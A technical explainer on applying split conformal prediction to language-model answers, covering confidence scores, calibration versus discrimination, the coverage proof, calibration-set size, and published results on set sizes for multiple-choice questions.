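# Conformal prediction for individual language model responses, and how it differs from judging preferences between responses

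## Background: grading one response and comparing two

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses already graded examples to turn a confidence score into a statement with a bounded error rate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out its theory in 2005, well before large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers now apply it to these models because the models write fluent text whether or not the content is true. The method can support a statement such as "this set of answers contains a correct one at least 90% of the time". That statement concerns responses that each pass or fail a check, but much of the data that developers collect about language models records which of two responses someone judged better.

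Suppose a model answers the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" with "1869". A response is acceptable if it passes a stated yes-or-no check. Here the check is a comparison with the reference answer, 1869, so the response passes. Another response, "The canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of construction", is also acceptable. People will differ over which of the two is better, since some readers want only the year and others like the context. The responses "1867" and "1769" are both unacceptable, yet most people would call "1867" better because it is off by two years rather than a hundred.

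A verdict on whether a single response is acceptable lets a user decide whether to rely on it or check the answer elsewhere. Developers can use a verdict on which of two responses is better to choose which one to show, or collect thousands of such verdicts to train a model towards the responses people favour. But the comparison alone gives a user no reason to rely on the better response.

### Raw confidence signals

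Users ordinarily have no reference answer to check a response against, so they need another way to estimate how likely it is to be acceptable. The usual estimates are based on the model's probabilities, the agreement among repeated samples, or the confidence the model states in its response.

**Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response is the probability of the whole response. This product shrinks as responses get longer, so researchers often take its geometric mean. For a response of n tokens:

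score = [p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₙ)]^(1/n)

where p(yᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The score requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold for their commercial models. It also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out, token probabilities reflect doubt over how to phrase an answer as well as doubt over what the answer is. A model with no doubt about the year may still divide its probability among "1869", "In 1869" and "It opened in 1869".

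**Agreement among repeated samples.** Here the user puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. This requires only text, but it multiplies the cost. Short answers are easy to compare, while longer ones need grouping by meaning, which is the idea behind semantic entropy. A second, smaller model checks whether two responses each imply the other. If so, they go into the same cluster, and a response that matches no existing cluster starts a new one. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula in its simplest form:

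H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the samples in cluster k. Suppose that seven of ten samples give 1869, two give 1867 and one gives 1859. The semantic entropy is then about 0.80 (with natural logarithms), against 0 if all ten agree and about 2.30 if all ten differ. This number describes the question and the spread of answers to it, as Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, note when they set the measure aside for their own study of single responses. The same 0.80 attaches to a response of "1869" and to the lone response of "1859". The share of samples that agree with a given response, 0.7 for the one and 0.1 for the other, does belong to the response. Neither number can reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time.

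**Stated confidence.** The user can ask the model to include a probability with its answer, and the model then writes, for instance, "1869, 95%". This method requires only one generation and only its text. Some researchers instead have another model rate how much hedging ("probably", "might") the response contains.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities may be reliable while the probabilities it states in words are not, or the reverse, so evaluators have to specify which signal they tested.

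### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of a confidence score. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Scores discriminate well if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones, regardless of the exact values.

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An ECE of 0 is perfect. For discrimination they use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC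 of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Two scores for these ten answers might look like this:

| | On the six right answers | On the four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.60 each | 0.60 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.99 each | 0.95 each | 0.374 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are right, but useless for finding the errors. Score B is badly overconfident, averaging 0.974, but a threshold of 0.97 would remove every wrong answer and keep every right one.

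The example is extreme, but real models can also do well on one of the two qualities and poorly on the other. Tao and colleagues measured both in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. For the score based on hedging, they found almost no correlation between calibration and ranking across models. That score was still the best of the three they compared, about 10% ahead of the runner-up on each metric on average. They had done only small-scale tests of the model that rated the hedging, so the lead may depend on that choice of rater.

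### How well the signals work in recent models

The stated confidence of the best recent models is informative, but how informative depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. These five models are evidence that accuracy and good confidence are different things. The paper emphasises that its most accurate model, Gemini 3.1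 Pro Preview, is not its best calibrated, but this is weaker evidence because that model tied for the best Brier score to three decimals.

It is less clear which signal works best. In one set of results in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.851 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.749 for agreement among ten samples. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, agreement did slightly better than stated confidence, at 0.810 compared with 0.785. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that agreement did better for another older model, GPT-4.1 mini, measured by rank correlation with correctness on graduate-level science questions. With only 50 questions, though, the differences are well within the margin of error. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that semantic entropy performed best overall in clinical question answering. Users probably have to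 test the signals on their own model and task to know which one to trust.

Language models are still quite overconfident on hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert-level questions, and its leaderboard lists a calibration error for most models, computed from their stated confidence with a root-mean-square variant of the ECE. After an update in September 2026, the leading model had 54.8% of answers right and a calibration error of 39%, while the second-place model had 46.5% right and an error of 20%. When the test first appeared, the errors were above 80%.

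Language models keep some ability to rank problems by their chance of solving them, even when no one has solved those problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. The AUROC of its stated probabilities was 0.714, which is respectable because excluding conjectures below 50% narrowed the range of probabilities and made ranking harder.

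### Why a raw score carries no error bound

A user who keeps only the answers with a score above 0.9 has no guarantee that at most one in ten of them will be wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models the same chart-reading quiz of 102 items, made from 34 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9 out of 100, and it was right on 97.1% of the items. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8, but it was right on only 84.3%, an error rate of about 16%.

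Token probabilities are no more stable, because they depend on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token scores of fixed answers from five open models on four datasets, placing each answer in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which included a request for a confidence estimate. The number of errors was the same in both cases. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

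Good discrimination is not enough either. Score B in the table ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but a user who sets the cutoff at 0.9 keeps all four wrong answers. Only someone who has seen which answers were wrong would know to set it at 0.97, and graded examples can provide that knowledge. One way to use them is to rescale the score to match the observed frequencies. This often helps, but the result is still an estimate without a guarantee for the next question.

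Conformal prediction uses the graded examples to choose a cut-off that leaves out the correct answer with probability at most α, an error level the user sets in advance. This works with any model and any score, even a poor one, provided that the graded examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*).

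The graded examples are called the calibration set, but having one does not make the confidence calibrated in the sense of the previous paragraphs. The bound holds whether or not the confidence is calibrated. If the score is poor, the method has to keep more candidate answers to reach the same error level.

### Model judges and preference labels

All of this requires graded examples. A computer can grade a date by comparing two strings. Human grading of longer responses is slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that rates responses or chooses between them. Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's o3-mini to check whether each response matches the reference answer. Scale Labs cautions that a different judge or prompt could change the grades in some edge cases, such as when it is unclear how much numerical precision is enough. The choice of grader can affect more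 than edge cases. When Sánchez audited the automatic grader in his main experiment, a document-search task separate from the chart quiz, he found that several of his conclusions depended on it. An error bound for "acceptable" responses therefore holds only for the particular check used to grade them.

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or model judged better. For "1867" against "1769", the label would reasonably favour "1867". But it would look the same as the label for a pair with a correct winner, because it records only the outcome of the comparison and doesn't grade either response. Preference labels also differ in how they can be checked. We can use the canal's opening date to check whether "1869" is acceptable, but no comparable fact shows whether the bare year is better than the full sentence. Researchers therefore usually check a label against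 the verdict of other people, who have biases of their own, as model judges do.

The same confidence signals are available for preference labels. A developer can run a model judge ten times on a pair of responses and count the votes, or ask it for the probability that one response is better. Suppose one response says the Suez Canal opened in 1867, the other says 1769, and the judge gives a probability of 0.9 that the first is better. That probability may be well calibrated, since people might agree with the judge on nine in ten of the pairs to which it gives 0.9. But the canal opened in 1869, so a user who relies on the preferred response has the wrong year.

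## The coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used form of conformal prediction. For each new question, it returns every candidate answer that passes a cutoff set using the graded examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, credit Papadopoulos and colleagues with introducing this form in 2002. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer's 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, covers the wider theory. The original form, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which takes far too much computation for a large language model. The split form does not retrain the model, so it takes little more computation than running the model on the graded examples.

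### The procedure

The user needs a model, n calibration examples and an error level α. In the simplest case, each example is a question with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct.

1. Fix a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher the worse answer y fits question x. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question. This gives n numbers. The wrong answers play no part.
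3. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, compute the score of every candidate answer and return all the candidates that score q or lower.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that this score is 0.85, and that the new question asks when the Suez Canal opened and offers four options:

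| Option | Model's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes |
| 1867 | 0.20 | 0.80 | yes |
| 1859 | 0.08 | 0.92 | no |
| 1769 | 0.02 | 0.98 | no |

A threshold of 0.85 means that the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.15 on 90 of the 99 calibration questions. The set therefore keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, builds the same sets from p-values. The p-value of a candidate is

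p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (n + 1)

and the set contains every candidate with p > α. If 14 of the 99 calibration scores are 0.80 or higher, the p-value of "1867" is 15/100 = 0.15, so "1867" stays in the set. This does not mean that the canal opened in 1867 with a probability of 15%. It means that correct answers get a score this high about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule the candidate out at α = 0.1.

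### Why the guarantee holds

The theorem is short. If the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, and the user fixed the score without looking at any of them, then

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The proof in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses only the ranks of the scores. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

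The correct answer to the new question also has a score, although the user does not know which candidate's score it is. The set contains the correct answer exactly when this score is at or below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. The coverage probability is the probability that this happens.

All n+1 scores come from the same function applied to exchangeable examples, so the scores are exchangeable too. Reordering the examples does not change their joint distribution, so when all n+1 scores are sorted together, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks. The new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1−α.

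For example, with nine calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 9, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. The set excludes the correct answer only if the new score is the highest of all ten, and each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of being the highest.

The ranks also explain why the formula has n+1 in it. With 100 calibration examples, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest score, and a new score is at or below it with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. The 90th smallest score would give only 90/101, or 89.1%, even though 90% of the calibration scores are at or below it.

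The same calculation gives an upper bound on coverage if the scores are all distinct. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With 99 examples and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1 − α) is 90, which needs no rounding, so coverage is exactly 90%.

Ties never lower coverage below 1−α, but they can raise it well above the upper bound. If every answer gets the same score, the set always contains every candidate and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can exceed the upper bound by at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Ties are likely when the score is the share of ten samples that agree, because that score has only eleven possible values. Angelopoulos and Bates note that users can break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores.

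### The smallest usable calibration set

The k-th smallest score exists only if k ≤ n, which requires n ≥ (1−α)/α. The minimum is 9 examples for α = 0.1, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer examples, the convention is to set the threshold to infinity, so the set contains every candidate.

A small calibration sample cannot support a very low error level. With 50 calibration examples, the new score is the highest of the 51 about 2% of the time. Even the highest calibration score is therefore too low a threshold for an error level of 1%, and the data give no basis for choosing a higher one.

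With 99 examples and α = 0.01, the calibration set is just large enough, but the threshold is the highest calibration score. One question on which the model did very badly can therefore determine the sets for every later question.

### Why a poor model does not break the guarantee

The proof does not depend on what the score measures. If the model is bad, the correct answers to the calibration questions get high scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets.

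Suppose a model is badly overconfident, and on 15 of 99 calibration questions it gives the correct answer a probability below 0.01. These 15 scores are all above 0.99, and so is the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score. The sets will then include options that the model had almost ruled out. Or suppose the score is pure random noise. Each option then has a 90% chance of being in the set, whether or not it is correct. The set has 90% coverage but is useless, and on a question with four options it contains 3.6 of them on average.

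Rescaling the score to make it better calibrated would not change the sets, because applying the same increasing function to every score preserves their order. The sets' usefulness depends on how well the score distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The upper bound on coverage does not guarantee useful sets, because it limits how often a set contains the correct answer but not how many wrong answers it includes.

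### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The probability in the theorem averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the new question. A developer usually draws one calibration set and applies the resulting threshold to thousands of new questions. If the calibration questions happened to be easy for the model, the threshold is too low for all the new questions.

Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, works out how much the long-run coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If there are no ties, it follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1:

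long-run coverage ~ Beta(k, n+1−k)

The result does not depend on the model, the score or the kind of data. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, the mean is 1−α and the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2). For α = 0.1 this gives:

| Calibration examples | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | highest score | 90% | 9.0 points |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90% | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 90% | 0.9 points |
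| 9,999 | 9,000th smallest | 90% | 0.3 points |

With 99 calibration examples, long-run coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. So a developer who calibrates once on 99 examples and promises users 90% coverage has nearly an even chance of falling short, though usually by only a few percentage points.

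The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. For a target of 90%, Marques F. reports that keeping the long-run coverage within 5 points with 95% probability takes 128 examples, and keeping it within 1 point takes 3,448. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

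Because all the later questions share one threshold, their errors are not independent. With 99 calibration examples, the first new set has a 90% chance of containing the correct answer. If the first ten sets all miss, the chance for the eleventh is 90/110, or about 82%, because ten misses are evidence that the threshold is too low. The original guarantee still holds, since it describes the chance before anyone has seen how the sets perform.

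*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that coverage measured on a small test set varies more than the Beta distribution alone implies, so a developer checking coverage has to allow for this extra variation. With 999 calibration examples and 100 test questions, the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates gives a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points for the measured coverage, compared with 0.9 for the true long-run coverage. A measured coverage of 86% would therefore not indicate a problem.

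### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Some users will want more than an average over calibration sets. They can ask for long-run coverage of at least 1−α with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, where δ is the risk they accept of drawing a set that gives lower coverage. Learn Then Test, a related method for controlling other kinds of error, gives guarantees of this form.

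Split conformal prediction can meet this stronger demand if the user runs it at a stricter error level α′. Vovk gives a simple formula for it:

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 999 examples, α′ is about 0.061. The formula is crude, and with 99 examples it gives a negative α′. Vovk also gives an exact condition, based on the binomial distribution, that works with 99 examples. Under this condition, the user takes the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th, and the probability that the long-run coverage is below 90% is 2.5%. With the 94th smallest score, the probability would be 6.1%, which is more than the 5% the user accepts.

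The sets become larger because coverage now averages 95% when the user only asked for 90%. With 999 examples they grow much less, because an average coverage of about 91.5% is enough. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum number of examples also rises, from 9 for the marginal guarantee to 29.

Which guarantee is more suitable depends on how often the user recalibrates. If a company calibrates once and then answers a million questions, its coverage on all of them depends on one random draw of calibration examples, so it has good reason to accept the drawbacks of the stronger guarantee. If a team draws new calibration examples every week, weeks with high coverage will tend to offset weeks with low coverage, and the marginal guarantee describes its results over the year quite well.

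The stronger guarantee requires more than exchangeability. Suppose a developer randomly picks 99 questions from a 100-question exam for calibration and uses the remaining one as the new question. The 100 questions are exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee holds. But the 99 calibration questions determine the remaining one, so coverage given those 99 is either 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume for this kind of result that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Marques F. assumes an infinite exchangeable sequence, which also rules out the exam example.

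### The premises

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. A developer can therefore ensure exchangeability by sampling the calibration questions at random from the same stream of questions the system will face. Calibrating on a public benchmark and then answering customers' questions does not ensure it, nor does calibrating on last year's questions if users now ask about other things.

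Repeated questions are a less obvious problem. Suppose the 99 calibration examples are 33 questions in three wordings each, and the model's score is the same for all three wordings. The 90th smallest score is then the score of the 30th question out of 33. A new, unrelated question has a score at or below it with probability 30/34, or 88.2%, which is below the promised 90%. The standard deviation of the long-run coverage is also about 5.5 points, the value for 33 examples, rather than the 3 points for 99 distinct questions.

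Even when the premise holds, the guarantee is an average over all prompts, so coverage for one kind of prompt can be much lower.

Before calibration, the user can train the model and design the score on any data except the calibration examples. If the user included those examples, their scores would tend to be lower than the score of a new example, and the new score would no longer be equally likely to take each rank.

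This rule is easy to break without noticing. A developer might try 20 scores on the same 99 examples and keep the one with the lowest threshold, hoping for smaller sets. In the worst case, the scores are independent random noise on the same scale, and the coverage is the lowest of 20 draws from Beta(90, 10), which is about 84% on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a milder version as an exercise, in which someone picks whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration data. Choosing the score on one set of examples and calibrating on another avoids the problem.

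If the provider of a commercial language model updates it after calibration, new scores come from a different function than the calibration scores did, and the user has to score the calibration examples again.

The coverage guarantee applies to the true answer if the calibration labels are correct. If some are wrong, it applies instead to the answer that the grader would record for the new question. The set can miss the true answer only if it misses the recorded answer or the two differ. So if the grader is wrong on at most 5% of questions and α is 0.1, the set still contains the true answer at least 85% of the time.

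Whether the loss is this large depends on the kind of mistake. Random mistakes usually do less harm, because a randomly chosen wrong answer tends to get a high score, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger than necessary. Mistakes that the grader shares with the model are more dangerous, and they are a particular concern when the grader is itself a language model. Suppose that on the five calibration questions where the correct answer scored worst, the grader accepts the model's confident wrong answer instead. Five of the highest scores then become five of the lowest, and the 90th smallest recorded score is what should have been the 85th. The true coverage is therefore 85/100, so the grader's errors have reduced it by the full 5 points.

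## Set size and the choice of score, on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case for conformal prediction with language models, because the user can list and score every candidate answer. The theorem guarantees coverage, but the number of wrong options in the sets depends heavily on the score.

### Two scores

To get probabilities, researchers ask the model to answer with a letter, take the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescale these to add up to 1. Here f(x, y) is the resulting probability of option y on question x. Most studies then use one of two nonconformity scores.

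The **probability score** is the one from the Suez Canal example:

s(x, y) = 1 − f(x, y)

Papers usually call it LAC, for "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers".

The **cumulative score** adds up the probabilities of all options that are at least as probable as y, including y itself:

s(x, y) = Σ f(x, y′), over all options y′ with f(x, y′) ≥ f(x, y)

Papers call the cumulative score APS, for "adaptive prediction sets". The most probable option's score is its own probability, and the least probable option's score is always 1.

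The threshold of 0.85 from that example keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. The cumulative score needs its own calibration, so suppose its threshold is 0.97.

| Model's probabilities | Options kept, probability score | Cumulative scores | Options kept, cumulative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.95, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.70, 0.18, 0.08, 0.04 | 2 | 0.70, 0.88, 0.96, 1.00 | 3 |
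| 0.30, 0.28, 0.24, 0.18 | 4 | 0.30, 0.58, 0.82, 1.00 | 3 |

The cumulative score keeps an option with a probability of 0.08 on the second question but drops one with a probability of 0.18 on the third. The probability score never does this, because it applies the same minimum probability to every question.

That common minimum also lets the probability score give the smallest sets on average, provided the model's probabilities are accurate. Each option kept adds 1 to the total size of the sets and adds its chance of being correct to the coverage. Keeping the most probable options across all questions therefore reaches 90% coverage with the fewest options. But Angelopoulos and Bates note that coverage tends to be too low on hard groups of questions and too high on easy ones.

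The cumulative score is meant to even out coverage between hard and easy questions. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, a user could add options from most to least probable until their probabilities totalled at least 90%, and the set would have at least 90% coverage on every question. Real models' probabilities are not exactly right, so calibration replaces the 90% with a threshold taken from graded examples.

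*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when InternLM-7B, an open model, answered general-knowledge questions, sets with a single option were right 80% of the time under the probability score and 93% under the cumulative score. But the cumulative score produced larger sets, averaging 3.74 options instead of 3.23. The 80% figure also shows that the 90% guarantee does not apply to single-option sets on their own.

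### Coverage alone cannot rank methods

Even the random-noise score from the previous section has valid coverage, so the average size of its sets, m(1−α) on questions with m options, is a useful baseline for reading published results.

In the earliest such study of language models that its authors knew of, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta. They took 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. For each question they averaged the model's probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example, and used the probability score. They split each subject at random into equal calibration and test halves, and repeated this 100 times. The average set sizes for some of the subjects were:

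| Subject | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Random noise (calculated) | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Sets grow in every subject when α falls from 0.2 to 0.1. In formal logic, the sets are no smaller than those from random noise, so the model's probabilities are practically useless there, even though coverage is on target. Some subjects had fewer than 100 calibration questions per split, so results vary considerably between splits, but averaging over 100 splits removes much of that variation.

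Kumar and colleagues also tried using the k most probable options as the set for every question. Coverage fell sharply when k was small. To maintain coverage, a fixed k has to be large enough for the hard questions, whereas a conformal set can be smaller on easy ones.

Later studies find the same effect of α. When Ye and colleagues raised α from 0.05 to 0.3 for three sizes of Llama 2, the sets shrank steadily. The largest model had the smallest sets at every α, and the models' ranking did not change. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports larger sets for stricter coverage targets and smaller sets for stronger models.

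The main experiment of Ye and colleagues shows that models with similar coverage can differ widely in accuracy and set size. They tested eleven open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters on five tasks, with 10,000 questions per task. They used half of the questions for calibration and set α to 0.1. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. Under the probability score, average coverage was between 89.9% and 90.7% for all eleven models. Their accuracy ranged from 25% to 74%, and their average set size from 3.75 to 1.64.

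The least accurate of them, Falcon-7B, did no better than random guessing. The correct answer was always one of the four original options, so guessing among those four would be right 25% of the time and would need sets of 3.6 options on average for 90% coverage. Falcon-7B was right 25% of the time, and its sets averaged 3.75 options.

Set sizes are only comparable at the same coverage. Ye and colleagues compared the conformal sets of InternLM-7B with a simpler measure, perplexity, which converts the entropy of the model's probabilities into an effective number of options. Both gave an average size of 3.4 over the five tasks, but coverage ranged from 83% to 96% across tasks for the perplexity sets and only from 90% to 93% for the conformal sets.

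### When a more accurate model has larger sets

Ye and colleagues emphasise a different result, that more accurate models may be less certain. They name four pairs in which the more accurate model had larger sets. Their main figures average the set sizes from the two scores, but their appendices also give the sizes for the probability score alone and the averaged sizes after removing the two options that were never correct. In each cell below, the more accurate model comes first.

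| Task | Models and accuracy | Average of both scores | Probability score only | Average of both, four or fewer original options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Qwen-7B 55%, Llama-2-7B 46% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| Commonsense inference | Qwen-14B 91%, Yi-6B 76.5% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue | InternLM-7B 44%, MPT-7B 24% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.13, 3.75 |
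| Choosing a summary | InternLM-7B 34%, Falcon-7B 25% | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 3.69, 3.77 |

Three of the four reversals disappear under the probability score, and all four disappear without the two extra options, which no question needed. The reversals therefore come mostly from the cumulative score and the extra options, so they are weak evidence about the models.

The clearest example is Qwen-14B on commonsense inference, where sets had 1.01 options on average under the probability score and 3.03 under the cumulative score. The cumulative score can give a model larger sets because the model is confident and right. When a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.99, that option's cumulative score is also 0.99, which counts as a poor fit. If many correct answers score this high, the threshold has to be about 0.99 too. On a less clear question with probabilities of 0.70, 0.18,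 0.08, 0.03, 0.008 and 0.002, the set then keeps four of the six options.

Under the probability score, a more accurate model can still have larger sets, though the mismatches are smaller. On MMLU, Qwen-14B answered 64% of questions correctly and its sets averaged 2.39 options, while Gemma-7B answered 62% correctly and its sets averaged 2.23. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the top option. Suppose two models are each right on 70 of 100 questions. To reach 90% coverage, each model's sets must include the correct option on 20 of the other 30. If one model usually ranks it second on those questions and the other usually ranks it last, the first can use much smaller sets.

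### Newer models

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, ran both scores on newer models with medical exam questions, using 30% of the questions for calibration and α = 0.1. These are some of their results on AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, when they asked the models to reason step by step and gave no worked examples:

| Model | Accuracy | Set size, probability score | Set size, cumulative score |
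|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 5.11 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 5.71 | 5.15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21% | 5.71 | 5.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 3.09 | 3.96 |

The most accurate model here has sets two options larger than Llama 3.1 8B's under the probability score. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano have the same set size to two decimals, although their accuracy differs by 46 points.

The likely reason is that the questions have 5.71 options on average and these sets include all of them. When Machcha and colleagues added an option to abstain to every question, the set size for GPT-4.1 nano rose by exactly one, to 6.71. Sets include every option when the correct one gets a probability of practically zero on more than 10% of the calibration questions, because the threshold is then practically 1 and no option is excluded. The researchers took the GPT scores from OpenAI's API, which returned probabilities only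 for the top tokens, so a correct option missing from that list may well have counted as zero. They warn that such scores may contain artefacts of the implementation. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy also suggests this, since it is below the 28% of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

An earlier result for GPT-4 suggests that the scores are the problem. Ye and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they sampled 50 answers to each MMLU question and used each option's share of the samples instead. GPT-4 answered 82% of the questions correctly, the same as GPT-4.1 on AMBOSS, but its sets averaged 1.65 of six options, compared with 5.11 for GPT-4.1. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but the gap is too large to attribute to them with any confidence. Ye and colleagues also checked the sampling method on Qwen-72B, whose probabilities they could read. Its sets averaged 2.43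 options with sampling and 2.33 with the probabilities.

Sampling matters more now because OpenAI does not release token probabilities for its reasoning models. Machcha and colleagues had to leave those models out for this reason.

The study also shows that a poor score can hide a loss of information. Removing key details from the questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82% to 67%. Its set size stayed at 5.1 under the probability score but grew from 3.13 to 3.93 under the cumulative score. For Llama 3.1 8B, set size also grew under the probability score, from 3.09 to 3.76.

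They also conclude that an option to abstain makes models more uncertain, since it enlarged most models' sets. Part of this growth comes from having one more option. A set that contains every option grows by one when the question gains an option, even if the model's uncertainty hasn't changed. Set sizes therefore need to be adjusted before they can be compared across questions with different numbers of options.

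Small open models do better on MMLU than LLaMA-13B did in 2023, but their prediction sets are still much larger than a single answer. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports average sizes from 2.07 options for Qwen 7B to 2.56 for LLaMA 3B with standard conformal prediction, and its own variant reduces them by 0.07 to 0.17. At α = 0.05, the variant's sets averaged 3.68 options in computer security and 3.80 in high school computer science, compared with the 3.80 that random noise would give.

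### What the average size leaves out

Two methods whose sets have the same average size can be useful in different ways. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a score designed to produce as many single-option sets as possible. The experiment compared this score with RAPS, a version of the cumulative score that penalizes large sets. It used Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, with 5,000 calibration questions and 100 random splits. Both scores had 95% coverage.

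| Score | Average size | Sets with more than one option |
|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 2.60 | 78% |
| Singleton-optimised | 2.63 | 54% |

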